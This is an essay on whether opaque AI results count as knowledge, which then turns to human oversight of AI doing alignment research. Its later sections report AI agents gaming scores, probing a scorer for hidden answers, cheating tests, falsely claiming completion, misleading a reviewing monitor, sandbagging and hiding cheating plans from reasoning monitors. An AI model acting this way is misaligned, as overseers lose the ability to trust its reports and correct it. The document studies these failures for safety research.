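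Fukui argues that the rules belong to a time when nobody could check correctness directly, and proposes a public register of formal statements of famous problems. Anyone could submit a proof, and a kernel would check whether it was valid. This would have worked for the Riemann hypothesis, which Mathlib had already stated correctly, but it would have worked badly for Yang–Mills, where the first formal theorem was too weak. For the Riemann hypothesis, a two-year wait would add little to what the checkers established in a day, but it would give mathematicians time to write the proof out in full.

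## Is a reliable result knowledge if nobody understands it?

Number theorists can now use the Riemann hypothesis although nobody can explain the whole proof, and weather agencies publish forecasts from neural networks whose workings they cannot explain. Philosophers disagree about whether people *know* such results. On the traditional definition, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they have good grounds for believing it. Most of the dispute about AI is over the grounds, particularly whether a record of being right is enough.

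### Reliabilism

In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. On this view, called reliabilism, people can trust their eyesight without knowing how eyes work. Goldman compared a reliable process to a good espresso machine. If it makes a good cup today, it will probably make one tomorrow, even if its owner doesn't know how it works.

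In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) adapted this to computer simulations, which have far too many steps for anyone to follow. In their version, a person is justified in believing a claim about a simulation's results if the belief comes from a reliable simulation. Durán has since extended the account to other algorithms.

Goldman did not require people to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that anyone who calls a simulation reliable should be able to give reasons, and they list four sources of them:

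- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program solves the intended equations, and validation compares its results with measurements.
- **Robustness.** Researchers build several quite different models and see whether they agree. For example, two models of a flu epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and one of regions linked by travel, agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak.
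- **History.** Programmers know which techniques have worked before and which have failed.
- **Expert knowledge.** Experts can judge whether the assumptions are sensible and the results plausible. On its own, this is a rather weak source, because experts have their quirks.

These reasons need support too, and Durán and Formanek concede that they cannot say where the chain ends.

A more practical difficulty is that a record supports a new result only if the new situation is similar to the old ones, and people may not be able to tell whether it is. The Go program KataGo would have done well on history, expertise and robustness, since it had a long winning record, strong players trusted it, and other leading programs also misjudged ring-shaped groups. A reliabilist can say that KataGo is reliable in ordinary games and unreliable in ring positions, but nobody knew to make that distinction until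 researchers trained a program to attack KataGo.

The philosopher Eamon Duede calls trust based only on past success "brute inductivism". Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, replies that scientists usually have more to go on. Developers can build known physics into a model, and some systems indicate which of their outputs are doubtful. GenCast, a Google DeepMind weather model, produces ensembles, and forecasters can treat disagreement within an ensemble as a warning. To test whether the warning is any good, researchers calculate

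*spread of the forecasts / typical forecast error*.

A ratio near 1 means that the forecasts disagree about as much as they should, and GenCast's stayed close to 1.

Rathkopf is most concerned about errors that mislead later reasoning and that nobody can anticipate. KataGo's mistake was such an error until 2022, and the program's own estimates gave almost no warning of it. Now that people know about the ring, they can watch for it. Confidence scores therefore answer part of the objection, but people find some failures only by looking for them.

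### Sullivan on explaining with an opaque model

A model can be reliable without helping anyone understand anything. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the larger obstacle to understanding is usually "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it models, rather than the model's opacity.

Sullivan starts with a model that anyone can follow. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. The board ended up segregated, which shows how mild preferences *could* segregate a city. Finding out whether they actually do requires evidence about where people choose to live. Researchers published none until the early 1990s, and studying the model more closely would not have provided it.

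Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- The first identifies melanoma from photographs of skin. Doctors already have good evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, so the network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy.
- The second, Deep Patient, predicts dozens of diseases from medical records. It seems to rely partly on doctors' earlier decisions to order tests. It shows that such predictions are possible, but not why patients fall ill.
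- The third guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Shown five pictures each of a gay man and a straight man, it told them apart 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also picked up grooming and photographic conventions. Sullivan concludes that it explains nothing about the causes of sexual orientation.

The networks are equally opaque, so opacity cannot explain the difference. Sullivan grants that people who know only a model's inputs and outputs will learn little from it. But developers of neural networks know how they built and trained them, and can test which parts of an image matter. Jensen (2025) notes in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* that other writers commonly share Sullivan's view of link uncertainty.

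The account fits the hurricane model WeatherNext Cyclones quite well. Its forecasts have shown that coarse data are enough to predict a storm's strength, but meteorologists have not yet found what in the data makes this possible. If they find it and confirm it in real storms, they will understand more about why storms strengthen.

Does that understanding come from the model or just from the new evidence? Sullivan answers that a model still explains once the link is established, as Schelling's does. This is convincing for Schelling's model because everyone can see which mechanism the evidence supports. With a neural network, researchers may have good evidence about storms and still not know whether the network uses the mechanism that evidence supports.

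### Duede on suggesting ideas and justifying them

*We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen 2023) summarises Duede's argument, which separates two uses of an opaque model. Scientists may use the model to come up with a hypothesis that they then justify by other means. Its opacity is harmless in that case, just as it doesn't matter whether a chemist got an idea from a dream. They may also use the model's output itself as the justification, and then its opacity matters.

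The arc-melting study of predicted crystals is an example of the first use. Chemists believe GdPt₂Ge exists because they made it and measured its structure, so how the prediction arose does not matter. The predictions alone did not justify belief, since most of the predicted structures failed to form.

Rathkopf objects that scientists rarely treat a good model's output as a mere suggestion. Biologists use AlphaFold's structures to decide which experiments to run, so they already give them some credence. Weather forecasts are a clearer example. The service OpenSnow uses GenCast to help backcountry skiers, who must decide whether to go before they can know if the forecast was right. Duede's distinction therefore works for cases in which somebody independently tests the output in time, but it doesn't explain what justifies acting without such a test.

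### Koskinen on trust and responsibility

Koskinen's argument about those remaining cases starts from the fact that scientists depend on colleagues whose work they cannot check, often because they lack the expertise. Many philosophers hold that this dependence is acceptable only if scientists can trust those colleagues in a moral sense. A colleague who fakes data betrays that trust, whereas an object such as a climbing rope can fail but cannot betray anyone. Training, peer review and documentation give scientists grounds for trusting one another, but these safeguards also depend on honest people.

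Scientists also use instruments they don't understand. On the usual view, they are trusting the people who built the instrument, who understand it and can answer for it. With many AI systems, even the developers cannot follow how the system reaches a result. Koskinen concludes that nobody can take full, informed responsibility for it, and that philosophers have no satisfactory account of how trust works in AI-based science.

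Koskinen gives the example of a small printed patch designed to fool image classifiers. When the patch appears in a photograph, the classifier labels the whole scene a toaster. Nobody is entirely sure why this works. A scientist would notice a seagull labelled as a toaster, but might miss a subtler mistake. Nobody could have vouched in advance that the classifier would not make one. Koskinen accepts that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists test such systems, but objects that they treat reliability as enough for trust.

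Perhaps the strongest reply is that human minds are opaque too. Scientists cannot trace how a memory or hunch formed, but their colleagues still trust them. Their colleagues can do so because their fields have methods for catching common human errors, and scientists expect one another to use them. People could likewise take responsibility for testing an AI system, stating its limits and correcting it when it fails. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* makes the related point that people who act on a system's results must properly assess whether it is trustworthy.

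Koskinen rejects this reply. Scientists ask for a public justification that others can examine, and they do not accept a colleague's private thought process as a reason to believe a claim. An opaque system may not provide a public justification.

ECMWF's staff fixed the false rain in its learned weather model without understanding the whole network. ECMWF also publishes the model's scores and a list of its known faults, so outsiders have a public justification for relying on the forecasts in general, and an organisation to hold responsible when they are wrong. The reply to Koskinen works well here because errors show up within days, but it works less well for an AlphaFold structure that no one ever tests. A formal proof avoids most of the problem because anyone with a suitable computer can check its steps without understanding the model that wrote it.

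### The AlphaFold trilemma

*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* presents three claims about AlphaFold that look plausible separately but cannot all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. A prediction that nobody has tested is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows it or has any way of getting at it.

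The case for the first claim is that scientists rely on AlphaFold's structures much as they rely on measured ones. In support of the second, the paper points out that astronomers know Halley's comet will return in 2061 because they know the laws that govern its motion. By contrast, if a "science guru" often guessed future Nobel-winning discoveries correctly, the guesses would not count as scientific knowledge. Likewise, someone with one of a million lottery tickets knows the odds but does not *know* that the ticket will lose. The third claim is plausible because information in a sealed box that fell from the sky would not become part of science while nobody could open it.

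The claims conflict in the case of a protein whose structure AlphaFold has predicted but nobody has measured. If the prediction is scientific knowledge, the second claim requires it to follow from some principle of protein folding that is also scientific knowledge. No person knows such a principle. If AlphaFold has learned one, it is in the network's parameters, where nobody can read it, so the third claim rules it out as scientific knowledge.

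The paper gives up the third claim, drawing on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that scientific knowledge belongs to science as a social system, so a reviewed textbook in a library contains knowledge even if nobody has its contents in mind. For Bird, something counts as knowledge if it can be stated as a claim, has passed through mechanisms that filter out falsehoods, and feeds into further research or decisions. The paper argues that AlphaFold's hidden principle meets these conditions, since researchers keep checking the system's predictions and using them to choose what to study. Bird still regards human access as the main way knowledge serves its function, but the paper does not require human access at all.

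This solution depends on AlphaFold having found a principle of folding. The paper assumes that it has, but leaves open whether the network uses shortcuts instead. AlphaFold was confidently wrong about the unbound protein 4E-BP2, and such models have trouble with mutations. Both problems suggest that it has learned something narrower than a general principle of folding.

Another option is to relax the second claim and accept enough data and good methods for filtering out errors in place of a known principle. The paper argues that this would only confirm AlphaFold's reliability, which everyone already accepts.

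Giving up the first claim, at least for untested structures, seems to cause fewer problems. Scientists don't always use predicted and measured structures in the same way. With the coral protein, for example, crystallographers rejected a confident prediction because it conflicted with the X-ray data. This weakens the paper's objection that "quasi-knowledge" would be an empty label because scientists use both kinds of structure alike. The lottery argument also applies, because for a residue in AlphaFold's highest confidence band, a biologist knows the odds of a large error but not whether that particular prediction is right. Biologists can keep using such predictions as well-supported hypotheses without calling them knowledge.

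### Producing more and understanding less

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, worry that scientists will think they understand more than they do. They observe that scientists hope to use AI to summarise the literature, stand in for human participants, analyse huge datasets and referee papers. These hopes present AI as more objective than people and able to grasp more, and experiments suggest that people trust sources that seem to have such qualities. Scientists who come to treat AI as a trusted colleague then risk three illusions:

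- **Explanatory depth.** They mistake a model's accurate predictions for an understanding of their own.
- **Exploratory breadth.** They think they are considering every testable hypothesis, but consider only those that suit AI tools.
- **Objectivity.** They think a tool has no point of view, or represents every point of view, although it reflects its developers and training data.

If most researchers use the same tools on the same kinds of question, they may miss errors and other approaches. Messeri and Crockett compare this to planting a field with a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to disease. Illusions of understanding make the narrowing hard to notice. Science would then "produce more but understand less". Better models would not solve this problem and might make it worse by encouraging more trust.

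The experiments Messeri and Crockett cite are mainly evidence for the illusion of explanatory depth. In one, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon said they understood it better themselves, without having it explained to them. People also overestimate their own knowledge after searching the internet for explanations, and students do the same after answering test questions with AI's help. Most participants were students or members of the public, so it is unclear how far the results apply to scientists working in their own field. Messeri and Crockett also cite evidence that scientists in many fields have made overoptimistic claims based on machine learning, and they think the likely cause is a poor understanding of its limits.

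Their evidence for the illusion of breadth is less direct. For instance, when online studies became popular in social science, researchers came to use questionnaires more than observations of behaviour. This shows that a convenient tool can change what people study, but not that researchers failed to notice the change.

OpenAI's release of hundreds of mathematical results fits the first half of their warning, because it contained far more than specialists could digest. But mathematicians were mostly well aware of what they did not understand. Terence Tao, for example, ranked new proofs by how digested they were. Lean may have helped mathematicians stay aware of this, since it lets people confirm that a theorem is correct without feeling that they have followed the argument.

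Professional Go players tried more new moves, and better ones, after programs overtook them, which is some evidence against narrowing. Lee Sedol's complaint about copying suggests the opposite. Go players also find out quickly when they have misunderstood an idea, because they have to play the next game without the machine.

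## What this means for human oversight of AI

AI companies now rely on their own models for AI research, including writing code, running experiments and proposing methods for training the next models. Some of this is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Company staff and outside evaluators therefore have to judge research they did not do. A wrongly accepted protein structure may cause a drug project to fail, but if staff and evaluators wrongly accept a claim that a new model is safe, the company may release a dangerous model and then use it to help decide whether its successor is safe.

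### How much AI research AI now does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

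A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. The company sorted about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how each kind of task was done, and a separate Claude model rated it from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, AI does most of a task from general instructions and people only supervise. No task reached level 5, but more than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI. The estimate is itself AI-led research, and outsiders cannot repeat it because the records are private.

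METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, studied AI progress inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. On a combined score from many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's staff guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speedup. They also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

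People see very little of what the agents do. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August. An automatic system blocked about one in 47,000 before the agent could act. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and roughly 50 of those go to a human reviewer.

### Why a safety claim is harder to check than a theorem

Mathematicians could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis against an agreed formal statement, but nobody has a formal statement of "this model is safe". Weather forecasters have no formal statement either, but they find out within days whether a forecast was right. A company cannot safely test a model this way, because it would have to put the model in a position to do serious harm and wait to see what happens.

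*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) examines this problem for the UK AI Security Institute. It distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, on which reasonable experts may disagree. People do some fuzzy tasks well, such as judging whether a photograph shows a bus, but on others their judgement is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research contains many tasks that people misjudge in this way.

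Human oversight of AI depends partly on deciding what test results mean. Researchers can measure whether a model answers honestly in a test, but they want to know how it will behave in real use. The model may behave differently if it detects the test. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that writes a test for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, and names the file `scheming_test.py`. Seeing that name would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, and a reviewer might not think to check for it.

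Overseers can also go wrong when they combine results. Suppose ten studies find no sign that a model is scheming, and each had a 50% chance of missing it. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is 1 in 1,024. Now suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, which has a one in five chance of being false, and every study misses the scheming if it is false. The chance that all ten miss it is then about 20%. Each study may be sound, but someone who counts them as independent will be far too confident that the model isn't scheming.

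### Carlsmith's case for starting with experiments

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues that people could automate this research safely but might well fail. AI systems could sabotage the research. Even if they don't, people may be unable to tell good research from bad, or companies may not give it enough time and computing power.

To address the problem of judging research, Carlsmith distinguishes empirical work from conceptual work. Researchers can check empirical work much as they do in other sciences, by rerunning experiments and testing predictions. Conceptual work, such as deciding whether evidence from weak models applies to much stronger ones, offers less feedback. Carlsmith would automate the empirical work first. If that goes well, it should produce better ways to understand what AI systems are trying to do and to check their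 output, which people could use when they hand the conceptual work over to AI.

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan of this kind, based partly on Carlsmith's, and argue that it could fail even if the agents are not scheming. Experiments that look clear-cut involve many small judgements, such as which behaviours to test and how to read an ambiguous response. Training on human approval teaches agents to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. In science, later work usually exposes errors so that they can be corrected, but with a powerful enough model, a disaster might be the first clear evidence of a mistake.

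Bowkis and colleagues also point to current models' behaviour on hard tasks. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely said that it had finished in 29% of samples. People can catch many such errors today. The prediction that errors will become harder to catch is plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often reviewers miss them.

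### What happened when agents did alignment research

Researchers have tested the first stage of Carlsmith's plan on problems with clear scores. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents a small-scale version of a central alignment problem, how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model plays the supervisor and labels the training data, with mistakes. A stronger model has to learn from these labels without copying the mistakes. The score is

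*(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)*,

where *student* and *teacher* are the strong and weak models' accuracies, and *ceiling* is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student at 70% scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, but another worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

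The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

- On mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often the right one, so they could ignore the supervisor.
- On coding questions, they ran the programs to see which ones worked.
- They tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest.
- They extracted hidden answers from the scoring system by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score went up or down.

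The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they changed the setup to stop them, the agents found new ones. The researchers did recognise the tricks afterwards, and they found the agents' real methods much quicker to understand and verify than to invent. They expect this to change if training continues to reward only results.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) broadened the task. Teams of five Claude agents tried to train small open models out of ten faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests, working for up to 48 hours on each. Each method had to improve several benchmarks at once without noticeably damaging the model's general abilities. For all ten faults, the top-scoring methods also improved results on another benchmark that was withheld from the agents.

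For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore see this as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison.

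In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best solution scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten faults, so the trial does not show what would happen with a fault nobody has thought to test for.

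The experiment is also relevant to the warning about shared assumptions. For flattery, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, while for power seeking, 95% used one general technique. If that technique has a hidden weakness, many results that seem separate may share it.

### Who caught the cheating

The agents produced 1,601 methods. At an hour each, one person would need 40 working weeks to read them. Claude models therefore did most of the checking. One model compared each method's code with the rules before the agent could run it. After each run, others read the agents' full records, including their written reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 cases.

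In 26 of the 39 cases the monitors caught, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a lucky score. In ten, it had built training data that imitated the benchmark, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewing model about a forbidden plan (some agents did more than one of these). Only one cheat reached the top three for its fault, and the researchers reported none of them as methods. The monitors may have missed other cases, because they and the agents were all Claude models and may share blind spots. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

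Two studies from 2025 suggest how much a model could deliberately hide. In *Automated researchers can subtly sandbag*, Gasteiger and colleagues found that Claude models told to undermine research tasks could sometimes do so without a monitoring model detecting it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tested auditing agents on a model trained to pursue a hidden goal. A single agent identified the goal in 13% of attempts, and the rate rose to 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many investigations.

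### Training models to show checkable work

Another approach is to train models to produce work that a weaker checker can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a small model, the verifier, to judge whether a solution was correct. They also trained a larger model to convince the verifier, using correct solutions when it played the "helpful prover" and wrong ones when it played the "sneaky prover". Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover's solutions became easier to check.

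People who had taken no part in the training also judged the helpful solutions more accurately as it went on, even with limited time. When the researchers instead trained a model only to get the right answer, people made nearly twice as many mistakes checking its solutions as they had before the training. But the model trained to be checkable gained only about half as much accuracy as the one trained only to be right. The method also produced a model that was better at deceiving people, who judged its sneaky solutions less accurately as training went on.

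Researchers trained the verifier on problems whose answers they already knew. Developers have no such known answers to check against when they judge whether a new model is safe.

Kirchner later worked on both experiments with Claude agents. In the second, agents had to write a short paper explaining each method before they saw its score, so that they could not invent a justification afterwards. A Claude model then rejected the method if its code did not match the paper's description. Mathematicians similarly compared OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof with its Lean code. Wen and colleagues suggest going further and training research agents to be legible.

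In debate, an older idea, two models argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The hope is that pointing out a flaw is easier than hiding it. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using debaters who had read a story and judges who had not. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

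These are large gains, but the debaters could quote from a text that the judges had not seen. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), tested a wider range of tasks. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, as in mathematics or logic, debate did not reliably beat having the judge answer alone. Debate also takes more work, since somebody has to run two debaters and read their arguments. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing forms of debate suit claims that rest on a chain of deductions. A safety assessment more often rests on many uncertain, related findings, and someone would still have to decide after the debate how much those findings support one another.

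### When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts

The monitors in Chen and colleagues' experiment had an advantage because the agents often wrote down what they were planning. One agent, for example, described resubmitting its model as "a lottery" before doing so. Companies could easily lose this advantage if they penalise a model for writing such things, because the model may then learn to leave them out.

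Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a model on coding tasks in which it could cheat by making the tests pass without writing a working program. A second model read the first model's written reasoning and flagged plans to cheat. When the researchers also penalised the first model for flagged reasoning, it learned to hide its plans but still cheated at a significant rate. Someone who monitored only the written reasoning would have seen a large improvement and might have concluded that the penalty had worked. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers not to put strong pressure on what models write in their reasoning. Google reported a similar result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). Penalising shortcuts in the written reasoning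 made a model mention them less, but this did not show that the model took fewer shortcuts.

Training for checkable output carries a similar risk if the checker rewards an explanation for looking acceptable and nobody has an answer key.

### Giving reviewers time and access

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes legislation to give people more time. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside AI companies, and limit how fast AI can build its own successors. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself. Amodei rejects a complete pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that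 AI can be built safely.

METR's assessment of Anthropic gives some idea of what evaluators could do during a wait of 60 to 90 days. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for 78 days, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data to answer essentially one question, how much faster Anthropic's research was going, and they remained very uncertain about the answer. A larger team could do more, but that wait would not be long for a full assessment of a new model.

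Access helped METR's staff more than the public. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. Everyone else has to trust METR's judgement. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and other work.

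Even so, the evaluators found something the public could not have known. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public one said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private one added that a factor of more than two seemed plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

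A 2025 experiment also shows the value of access to a model's internals and training data. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues asked four teams to investigate a model with a secret goal. The three teams with this access all found the goal. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, as an ordinary customer would, and did not find it.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's plan outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that an established company would shape the rules to suit itself. The worry is reasonable, since large companies can afford evaluators and waiting periods more easily than small ones. But it concerns who should write the rules, and it doesn't show that reviewers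 can manage without more time.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) supports Amodei's view that states should be free to pass stricter laws. But he considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and argues that the company is pushing its rivals to race while asking for limits on the pace of AI development. In an earlier piece, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the redacted evidence without the company's permission.

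More time and access will help only if reviewers can recognise flaws. Bowkis and colleagues propose a test in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, with AI assistance, tries to find them. This would measure the reviewers' error rate, as blind contests do for protein modellers. But the planted errors would have to resemble those that AI systems make unprompted when doing research, and people may not know about some of those, just as KataGo's users did not know about the ring.
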